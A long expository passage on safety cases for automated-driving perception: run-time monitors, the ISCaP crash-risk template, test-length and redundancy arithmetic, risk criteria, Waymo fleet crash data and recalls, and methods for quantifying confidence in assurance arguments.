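The same difference affects OOD detection in general, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined how a perfect OOD detector would perform. They combined two image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including new kinds of objects, blurred or brightened pictures and adversarial attacks. Even for new objects, the easiest case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had recognised correctly.

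An invented example shows why this matters more for a good pedestrian detector. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of those but in only 0.1% of familiar frames. Over 100,000 frames, it would miss pedestrians in 200 unfamiliar frames and 99 familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch only 67% of these misses, and it would also flag 800 frames in which the pedestrian detector had missed no one.

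Guérin and colleagues recommend testing monitors on how well they detect the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. This requires no new type of monitor, since developers can already compare the network's outputs with the labels. They also suggest teaching a monitor what is normal using only the training images that the network gets right. In their tests, this raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%.

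Uncertainty estimates are meant to identify errors more directly, but Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues note in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) that uncertainty correlates imperfectly with detection errors, so no threshold cleanly separates correct detections from incorrect ones. Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that uncertainty methods could detect some unfamiliar images but were not enough for reliable out-of-distribution detection on their own.

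### Missed pedestrians without a box

The most serious objection to relying on uncertainty estimates in pedestrian detection is that many missed pedestrians produce no detection to score. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (2023) explains that detectors provide uncertainty for each detection but not for the image as a whole. If the detector treats a pedestrian as background, it may output no box for that pedestrian, and a monitor that checks only the reported boxes will not flag the error.

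Developers have several partial remedies. They can let the monitor examine candidate boxes that scored too low for the detector to report, or use a network that classifies every pixel, so that even a missed person's pixels have an uncertainty estimate. In an ensemble, one network may find a person whom the others miss, although networks trained on the same images tend to have the same weaknesses. Tracking can reveal that the detector has lost a pedestrian it found earlier, and radar or lidar may detect one whom the camera never found.

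The perception system can also estimate uncertainty for a whole image, so that the car can slow down when the scene is difficult to interpret. This is more useful for fog or glare than for a single pedestrian in an otherwise clear image.

### How much a safety case can rely on the monitor

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how much a monitor can contribute to a safety target. In slightly simplified form, the probability of a dangerous failure without a warning is at most

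t(1 − d) + u

where *t* is the upper limit on the failure rate from testing, *d* is the share of failures the monitor demonstrably catches, and *u* is the probability that the car is outside its intended operating conditions. Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails in that case, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything outside those conditions.

In the stop-sign example, the target is 0.002 and *u* is 0.0005, so *t* can be at most 0.0015 without a monitor. The monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures (42.5%) in a test, but at the required confidence of 99.99%, this result supports a catch rate of only 30%. That raises the permitted *t* to 0.0021, a much smaller increase than the measured catch rate suggests.

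Advanced OOD detectors do not receive the same credit in the calculation. Developers can measure how often these detectors raise false alarms on normal images, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. Every test uses chosen examples, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In Yan and Elger's comparison, SML flags fewer normal pixels than softmax confidence on Lost and Found (14.5% against 45.6%) but more on the Obstacle benchmark (91.3% against 3.8%).

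Kläs and colleagues still recommend OOD detectors as a "last line of defense", but consider it questionable to include them in the calculation. They make an exception for simple checks whose effect developers can estimate. For example, if half of all cases outside the intended conditions happen because the car has left Germany, and GPS detects 99% of those, the GPS check removes about half of *u*. This is sensible because the car benefits from the OOD detector, but the safety case doesn't depend on the detector's unknown detection rate.

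Developers can measure what share of the detector's errors within the ODD the monitor catches, but this becomes harder as the detector improves. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of misses, testers need 29 independent misses, and the monitor must flag all of them. If the detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, testers need about 29,000 pedestrians to collect 29 misses. Developers could create more misses with artificial fog or darkness, but then they would have to show that the monitor catches ordinary misses equally well.

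Testing the detector and the monitor together is often easier. In the usual test with 3,000 independent pedestrians, the detector can miss 30 of them and still pass if the monitor flags every miss in time. The test must also count false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that flags every frame would pass.

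## From perception error rates to crash risk

Passing a test on 3,000 pedestrians establishes a limit on how often a detector and monitor miss people, but the top goal of the safety case concerns how many people the car hits. A per-frame miss rate does not determine that number. As in the stop-sign example, a 5% rate could mean scattered misses that the tracker bridges, or one car in twenty that the detector never sees.

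To estimate a crash rate from the error rate, developers need to know how often a miss could lead to a crash, how many frames the detector would have to miss for that to happen, and whether misses are isolated or occur in consecutive frames.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety cases did not link perception error rates to crash risk. With engineers from the Japanese supplier DENSO, they wrote a GSN template for this step, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by misperception occurring in any given frame is below a set limit, assuming the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

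The template divides this probability among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would make the car do something dangerous in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the car pulls out. Isolated errors that the car can absorb do not count. For each pattern, developers set upper limits on three quantities:

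- **Exposure:** how often the scenario occurs
- **Misperception rate:** how often the detector makes a hazardous sequence of errors in that scenario
- **Crash rate:** how often such a sequence ends in a crash

The limit for the whole detector is then

P(crash) ≤ residual + Σ (crash rate × misperception rate × exposure)

where the sum runs over all patterns. The patterns must not overlap, or developers would count some crashes twice.

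Developers then split the misperception rate by conditions that affect perception but not the way the car drives, such as lighting or the colour of other vehicles. They multiply the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs within the scenario, and add the results. The frequency has to be specific to the scenario because the condition and the scenario can be linked. Rain, for instance, makes both poor visibility and slippery roads more likely.

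The residual covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a list of pre-crash scenarios by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the residual. But this is a share of crashes, so developers would still have to convert it into a probability per frame. It also comes from data on human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do.

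ISCaP has a practical advantage for networks that developers retrain often, because a new version of the detector changes only the measured error rates at the bottom of the argument. The limits above them follow by arithmetic. These rates also trace back to a specific hazard, unlike the safety-weighted metrics that average over all errors.

### A lidar detector and a stopped car

Salay and colleagues analysed one pattern in full. A car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle, and PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, misses it. The car then stops braking and may even accelerate, because its planner treats the road as clear.

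They found from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle. A rough calculation confirms this. The car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins. If it then accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop at its maximum braking of only 2.86 m/s². A slightly longer interruption would cause a collision. With brakes capable of 8 m/s², the same car could survive an interruption of about 0.9 seconds, so the requirement for the detector depends partly on the brakes.

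At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracker keeps the stopped vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If *p* is the chance of a miss in each frame and the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is

Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, for l = 14 to 55

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose *l* frames out of 55. They measured *p* on KITTI frames with a car ahead, separately for crowded scenes with more than 10 objects within 40 metres.

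| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to 0.0000998, or about one hazardous sequence in 10,000 encounters. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle at every junction and a junction every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450 completes an encounter, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. They set the crash rate to 1, as if every hazardous sequence ended in a crash. Multiplying the three figures gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

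The car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the limit allows one crash in about 126 hours, or roughly 5,000 km at 40 km/h. Counting encounters gives the same distance, since 10,000 of them at 500-metre intervals also make 5,000 km. Human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one in about 400,000 km, according to figures that Smart Cities Dive took from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The limit for this single scenario is about 80 times the human rate for crashes of all kinds.

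Much of the limit reflects a lack of data, so it does not mean that the detector is 80 times worse than a person. With the measured miss rates instead of their upper limits, the same formula gives one crash in about 850,000 km. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the limit, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars there. Collecting more frames of crowded scenes would therefore be the most efficient way to lower it.

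The limit for crowded scenes is also less reliable than it looks. The miss rate of 0.045 comes from only three misses in 67 frames, and Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is poor for such small counts. An exact 99% interval raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.110 to about 0.154. The chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene then rises from 0.2% to 3.6%, and the overall limit becomes one crash in about 320 km.

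### When one miss makes the next more likely

All of these figures assume that detection errors are independent from one frame to the next. This is implausible when the detector gets almost the same view of a stopped vehicle ten times a second. Salay and colleagues accept the assumption for typical cars but concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it.

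At the other extreme, misses could be fully correlated, so that the detector sees a given car in every frame or in none. The chance of a hazardous sequence is then the miss rate. Weighted by the two kinds of scene, it is 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070, or one in 14 encounters. The automated car would meet 14 stopped vehicles in about 7 km. The same test results support a limit of one crash in 5,000 km or one in 7 km, depending on how strongly misses are correlated, which the test did not examine.

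Neither figure is a prediction. The 5,000 km limit counts 14 scattered misses as a crash, although the tracker would bridge them. If misses were fully independent, the chance of even nine in a row during a normal approach would be about one in a billion. If this car ever hits a stopped vehicle because of missed detections, those misses will almost certainly have been correlated.

A small number of unusual vehicles can account for most of the crash risk. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of a kind the detector always misses, perhaps a low trailer with a load that scatters laser light. The measured miss rate would rise from 5.2% to about 5.3%, too small a change to notice in 1,479 frames. But the car would hit one of these vehicles about every 500 km, ten times as often as the calculated limit allows. Salay and colleagues sensibly propose separate formulas for typical and atypical cars,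 but developers would then need an upper bound on how common atypical cars are.

Developers have to record whole approaches and count how often the tracker loses the vehicle for too long, because no number of single images can supply the missing information. This treats each approach as one trial, so developers do not need to know how the misses within it depend on each other.

### How long a test has to be

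If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *N* trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A test of *N* trials without a failure therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. The rule explains the 3,000 pedestrians needed for goal G2, and it applies equally to encounters or kilometres:

| Claim | Test without a failure |
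|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | 3,000 pedestrians |
| Loses a stopped vehicle for too long in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 approaches, or 15,000 km with one every 500 metres |
| Has fewer police-reported crashes than the human drivers in the IIHS figures | 1.2 million km |
| Causes fewer deaths per kilometre than German traffic in 2019 | 750 million km |

A single failure raises the required test length from 3/p to about 4.7/p. The approaches in the second row are a realistic test and would support ISCaP's result for the stopped car without assuming independent frames. The test in the last row is not feasible before release, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about 17 years to complete it. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever developers retrain the network.

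Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated how much labelled data a test of super-human driving performance would need for perception alone. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019. In their most favourable case, automated cars have to be ten times safer, perception may account for half of the permitted risk, and testers label one frame every 10 metres. The test would still need 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of the country's annual economic output.

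Nobody can prove a perception system's effect on road deaths by direct testing before release. This conclusion still holds even though the safety factors are guesses, as Gottschalk and colleagues say openly, and automatic labelling has since become very cheap. Cheap labels are not reliable enough to serve as ground truth for such rare failures, and they do not reduce the amount of driving the test requires.

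### What a second sensor adds

Redundant sensors can reduce the amount of testing needed if their errors are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 1,000 objects and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Developers can then test each sensor's detector separately for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Each test takes about 3,700 objects at the stricter confidence that two tests require, while testing the pair together takes three million. In the favourable case of Gottschalk and colleagues, two independent subsystems reduce the 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, and three reduce them to 1.5 million.

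The gain shrinks very quickly if the errors are correlated. When two subsystems each fail with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately

ρp + p²

For two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000 objects, this gives:

| Correlation | Both miss the object | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
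| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a statistician would usually ignore, removes more than nine tenths of the benefit.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations between the errors of small image classifiers. For two networks trained on the same handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71. Training them on separate data lowered it to about 0.58, while using a different architecture or different starting weights made almost no difference. In a group of five networks, each right about 91% of the time, all five were wrong on 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on fewer than 1 in 100,000.

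They also trained networks to make different mistakes. This reduced the correlation, but pushing the networks hard to differ made each one much less accurate. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle worked better and brought the correlation down to about 0.25. The experiments used toy images, so the values do not carry over to cameras and lidar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. But the results show that developers cannot assume two networks make independent errors just because they were trained separately.

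KI Absicherung's example criterion did not address this gap. It allowed the detector to fail on 5% of inputs because a fusion component would catch the errors. If that component also fails on 5%, both fail on 0.25% of inputs when their errors are independent, but on 1.4% when the correlation between their errors is 0.25.

Physically different sensors can still fail together when the same conditions affect both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of objects in ordinary weather and 20% in heavy snow, which falls 1% of the time. Within each kind of weather, their errors are independent. Each sensor misses about 0.3% of objects overall, so if their errors were also independent overall, both would miss the same object about 1 time in 110,000. They actually do so about 1 time in 2,500, because nearly all joint misses happen in snow. If the developers exclude heavy snow from the ODD, and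 the car reliably recognises it, the rate falls to one in a million. Splitting the argument by perception conditions, as ISCaP does, makes this dependence visible.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring the correlation to justify the shorter tests takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To prove that joint misses are rarer than one in a million, testers have to look at millions of objects. The claim of independence therefore needs other support, such as a physical reason why darkness that blinds the camera doesn't affect the lidar. Independence remains an assumption for causes of failure that nobody has considered.

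Redundancy can also increase false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an object, it brakes for the false detections of both. Requiring both sensors to agree removes many false alarms, but the car then misses any object that either sensor misses.

### How much risk is acceptable

A proven crash rate supports a safety claim only in relation to a limit, and safety engineers derive limits from several different principles:

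| Criterion | What the developer must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Automated cars cause less harm overall than human drivers | An average can hide people who are worse off |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | The system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | The resulting failure rates may be unattainable |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Further safety measures would cost more than their benefit justifies | The best practicable system may still be unsafe |
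| Absence of unreasonable risk | No hazard leaves a risk that society would consider unacceptable | Somebody has to decide what is unreasonable |

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the criterion of a positive risk balance, which justifies approval only if automated systems promise to cause less harm than human drivers. The criterion is easy to explain, and developers can test it with accident statistics, but it allows harm to shift from one group to another. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 100 people, 10 of them children, while automated cars injure 30, 20 of them children. The balance is positive, but the risk to children has doubled. Developers should take this possibility seriously because research detectors often miss children.

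ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are based on the principle of absence of unreasonable risk. Under this principle, developers can set a separate risk limit for each hazard, so that lower risk for car passengers cannot offset higher risk for children. The principle does not specify the limits, and a developer could nominally meet it by setting them too high, so an assessor has to examine how they were set.

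Adler and Kläs propose combining a fixed target with a duty to reduce risk as far as practicable. The duty still matters once a developer has met the target, because a cheap improvement could save further lives. The two requirements also need different evidence. Better training data or a search for a better architecture supports the claim that the developer has done what is practicable. Only a test on data not used in development can show that the detector meets the target.

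A hypothetical budget shows how such a target becomes a requirement on the detector. Suppose the car may have no more police-reported crashes than the human drivers in the IIHS figures. Suppose also that perception is allotted half of this risk, and the stopped-car scenario a tenth of perception's share. The permitted rate for the scenario is then one crash in about 8 million km, or one in 16 million encounters. ISCaP's limit of one in 5,000 km is about 1,600 times higher. Even the estimate of one in 850,000 km, which ignores sampling error and assumes independence, is about nine times too high. Demonstrating the permitted rate directly would take about 48 million approaches without a failure. The car therefore needs another sensor or better brakes, and developers can learn this from the calculation before they spend years improving one detector.

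### Crash data from a driverless fleet

Once cars are on the road, developers can count crashes instead of calculating them. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes such a comparison and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes on similar streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where its cars drive most. The rates are per million miles:

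| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The result for pedestrians is especially relevant to perception. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. If that benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 84%, even allowing for chance in such a small count.

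The company that operates the cars carried out this analysis, but an independent one reached a similar conclusion. In the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised test vehicles. Because companies must report much more minor collisions than drivers do, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Counting only the incidents that met this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and this type of crash is the closest in the data to ISCaP's stopped-car example.

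The judgement is subjective, and the sample is much smaller than Waymo's, at 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The difference also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. But IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure, using a different method. Together, the two results are strong evidence that these cars have a positive risk balance for injuries on the streets where they operate.

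Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. By the rule of three, even if no deaths had occurred in 271.3 million miles (437 million km), that distance would only show a rate below 6.9 deaths per billion kilometres, a limit that is still above the German average of 4.0.

### What a low crash rate implies for the detector

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an upper limit on the rate of injury crashes caused by failures of its whole perception system, because any perception failure that injures somebody is also an injury crash. This limit directly supports a claim near the top of a safety case. It does not require assuming that errors in different frames are independent, because the crash rate already includes the effects of any correlation between them.

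This support does not extend to the individual sub-claims. The crash statistics would be the same whether the camera detector missed very few pedestrians or missed 5% of them while lidar and cautious driving prevented the crashes. Goal G2, which limits the detector to 1 miss in 1,000, could therefore be false in a car with an excellent crash record. A developer who copied only the camera detector into a car without lidar could not rely on Waymo's results.

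Changes to the software weaken the inference further. Waymo combines crashes from all its releases, because dividing them by release would leave too few for each. A new detector could be worse in some rare situation for millions of miles before the average crash rate changed. For this reason, the company does not use the statistics to decide whether a release is safe enough. It relies on a safety case whose top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process. In September 2026, Waymo also pointed readers to a paper with the acceptance criteria it applies before deployment (Waymo, 2026).

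Fleet operators could provide much better evidence about perception if they published detection errors as well as crashes. If Waymo's cars encountered a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, they would have had about 870 million such encounters. Waymo could use the cars' logs to measure how often the tracker lost the vehicle and for how long, which is the misperception rate that ISCaP has to calculate from single frames. The public files contain miles, crashes and benchmarks, but no detection errors. Other American operators do not even publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

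Investigations of individual crashes can fill part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues mention that the US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. One crash barely changes a crash rate, but the investigators may establish whether the car detected the child late, predicted the child's path wrongly or had no time to stop. Of these, only late detection would be evidence against a claim about the detector.

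### Recalls without collisions

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one was for cars not staying stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

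According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Waymo's cars have driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones several times. By the end of November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane incidents was to keep the cars off freeways.

The low crash rates cover only surface streets, so these recalls do not contradict them. The recalls concern a part of the ODD where Waymo did not yet have enough miles for a comparison. They also do not prove that a detector failed, because the cars may have detected the cones but misinterpreted what they meant. In that case, perfect cone detection would not have helped.

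The closed lanes belong in ISCaP's residual until somebody adds a pattern for them. Scenarios drawn from human crashes are a poor guide to this hazard, because people seldom mistake a construction site for an open road. Crash counts are also slow to reveal it. Even if the 11 entries were independent, the absence of a collision shows only that fewer than about 24% of such entries end in one. A developer who waited for enough crash data would have to let the cars enter many more construction zones, so the safety case needs a limit on the entries themselves.

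## Combining the evidence into one argument

A developer with a tested detector, checked labels, a run-time monitor and some fleet data still has to show that together they support the top goal, because none of them is strong enough alone. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that the strictest level in general functional-safety standards allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Learned classifiers typically err on between one input in ten and one in 1,000. Even at one error in 1,000, the rest of the system would have to catch at least nine out of ten errors to meet that level. The argument therefore depends heavily on the steps that connect the pieces of evidence, and a GSN diagram can look complete even when those steps have gaps.

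### Deductive steps above inductive evidence

A step in an argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and inductive if the premises only make the conclusion likely. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) proposes that reviewers weigh evidence only at the bottom of the argument tree, where they accept a claim once its evidence passes a threshold. Every step above that should be deductive, so that all the doubt in the case lies in the evidence.

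Reviewers weigh evidence by asking how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle, the standard testers use to judge each result, is poor. If the developers first check that the specification is testable, the oracle improves and an incorrect system passes only 13% of the time. A detector's oracle is the labels on its test images, so checking those labels can strengthen a test result without adding images.

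Rushby insists on deductive steps for two reasons. First, reviewers can check a deductive step by itself, whereas an inductive step has a gap that somebody has to cover elsewhere. Second, nobody can estimate the size of that gap, because an author who knew what was missing should have added it as a premise.

Rushby accepts the objection that strictly deductive steps are hard to write, but replies that assurance is hard and that inductive steps only make it look easier. Authors can also choose their intermediate claims freely, as mathematicians choose lemmas. Even so, Rushby suspects that deductive arguments suit claims about software correctness better than claims about safety, which a perception case has to support.

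### An argument over known insufficiencies

A common strategy in perception cases does not meet Rushby's standard:

- **Goal:** The risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable.
- **Strategy:** Argument over each known insufficiency.
- **Sub-goals:** The developers have mitigated brittleness, poor detection of children and unreliable confidence scores.

The goal can be false even if all the sub-goals are true, because the list may omit an insufficiency nobody has noticed. "Mitigated" also doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. A measure that halves the number of children the system fails to detect mitigates the problem, but may still leave far too many undetected.

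Developers can repair the step by setting a limit for each listed insufficiency and another for all unlisted causes combined. Suppose five known insufficiencies each cause at most 1 miss per 10,000 nearby pedestrians, and all other causes together add at most 5 per 10,000. The total is then at most 10 per 10,000, which satisfies Goal G2's limit of 1 in 1,000. ISCaP has the same form, as it includes a residual for unlisted crash patterns.

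The step is now deductive, but the claim about other causes takes a lot of testing to support. To show with 95% confidence that these causes account for fewer than 5 misses per 10,000 pedestrians, testers need about 6,000 independent pedestrians with no such miss, twice as many as a direct test of G2 requires. A list of insufficiencies helps developers improve the detector, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing they need.

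### One assumption under three branches

The branches of a perception case may also depend on each other. Suppose a developer supports G1, the claim that missed pedestrians do not make the braking system unreasonably risky, as follows:

```
           G1: The risk is acceptable
          /            |             \
  G2: Few         G3: Robust to    G4: Monitor
  misses          fog and noise    flags misses
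          \            |             /
      A1: The test images represent the ODD
```

The three branches are often less independent than they look, because developers use one collection of images for all of them. For G2, they test the detector on the original images; for G3, they add artificial fog; and for G4, they count how many of the detector's misses the monitor flags. If the images all come from one summer in one city, that single defeater weakens every branch.

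Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of A1. Each branch has a 98% chance of being true if A1 holds and a 50% chance if A1 does not. Each branch then appears about 93% likely to be true. If the branches were independent, the chance that all three are false would be about 1 in 3,200. Because they all depend on A1, the chance is about 1 in 80.

The effect is most serious when the branches are meant to back each other up, such as when the monitor has to catch objects the detector misses. It does no such harm when the case needs every branch to be true, because the chance that all three are true is 86%, slightly higher than the 81% for independent branches.

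Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, also warn against assuming that failures are independent. Developers can replace A1 in the diagram with a goal that has its own evidence and connect all three branches to it. They can also test the monitor on recordings another team made in other cities. The labels need the same treatment because all three tests use them.

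### Confidence passed up the tree

One way safety engineers express confidence in an assurance case is to attach a separate confidence argument at an assurance claim point. Rushby objects that authors cannot tell when they have enough confidence claims, so they may add more instead of repairing a weak step.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance quantify such arguments with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probabilities of several variables depend on each other. The variables in their network include the appropriateness of the data, the robustness of the model and the coverage of the tests. A Bayesian network can represent a shared assumption such as A1, but only if its author links the assumption to the variables that depend on it.

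Researchers in Safe AI Engineering, the successor to KI Absicherung, use subjective logic, which is related to the Dempster-Shafer method that Valeo tried. It likewise divides a weight of 1 into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. After *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, the usual values are

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also assign an opinion to every link in the tree to express how well the premise supports the conclusion. Their rule for combining sub-claims depends on whether the parent claim needs all of them, needs only one, or draws on them as separate evidence for the same point.

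In one example, each link in the argument has a belief of 0.95. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top goal reaches only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the links. With weaker evidence, the belief is 0.74, the disbelief 0.05 and the uncertainty 0.21.

One sub-goal in the example has no evidence, but this does not lower the result. Herd and colleagues combine it with another sub-goal as separate evidence for the parent claim, using a rule under which a source without evidence has no effect. With perfect evidence for the other sub-goal, belief in the parent claim is 0.91, but it would be about 0.3 if the claim required both sub-goals. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the evidence. They also acknowledge that some of their rules assume independent evidence, which is often wrong when several metrics use the same dataset or model.

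Another problem is deciding whether a number measures a detector's performance or confidence in a claim about that performance. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, study a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in a test. They convert these counts into a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, then add some uncertainty because they do not know the quality of the dataset. This belief is essentially the share of cones found, whereas confidence in the claim should depend on the recall required. The same counts would make it almost certain that the detector meets a requirement of 90% recall and almost certain that it fails one of 99%.

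### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which confidence should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters that developers have considered and then eliminated or mitigated (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for systems with learned components and distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a second test in which the detector misses 40 of 10,000 pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery that all the test images show summer.

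Reviewers examine the defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, and check its logic before they calculate confidence in it. A side-claim can state the conditions under which a step holds, such as that a list of hazards is complete. Reviewers may leave a doubt unresolved only if its risk is negligible, or if the risk is minor and there are few others like it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replace their earlier formulas, which always produced very low confidence in the top claim. The new method chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. The table shows some of the results for three sub-claims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

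| Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| The parent needs all of them, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| The parent needs all of them, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| The strongest already removes every doubt that the others remove | Highest value | 0.90 |
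| Each removes doubts about the whole claim independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three inputs can therefore produce almost any result above 0.5, so authors mainly have to justify the relation they choose between sub-claims. The last formula would be wrong for evidence that depends on A1, because the sub-claims share a source of doubt. When authors do not know how sub-claims are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several formulas and investigating further if the results differ greatly.

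The 2025 method is also less strict than Rushby's original rule. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer deductive steps, but they accept that these are not always feasible and let authors record a missing sub-claim as a residual doubt. This helps only if the doubt is insignificant. For a pedestrian detector, the missing sub-claim may concern undiscovered insufficiencies, which developers cannot assume are harmless.

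### Objections to numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA, reviewed existing methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can give implausible results. In one example, safety depends on eliminating two hazards and on having a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety falls only from 90.0% to 86.4% under one method. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, here that the list is complete, so the result would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. Reviewers would in any case have rejected the argument before calculating. Multiplying is also right when an argument depends on a list of known insufficiencies.

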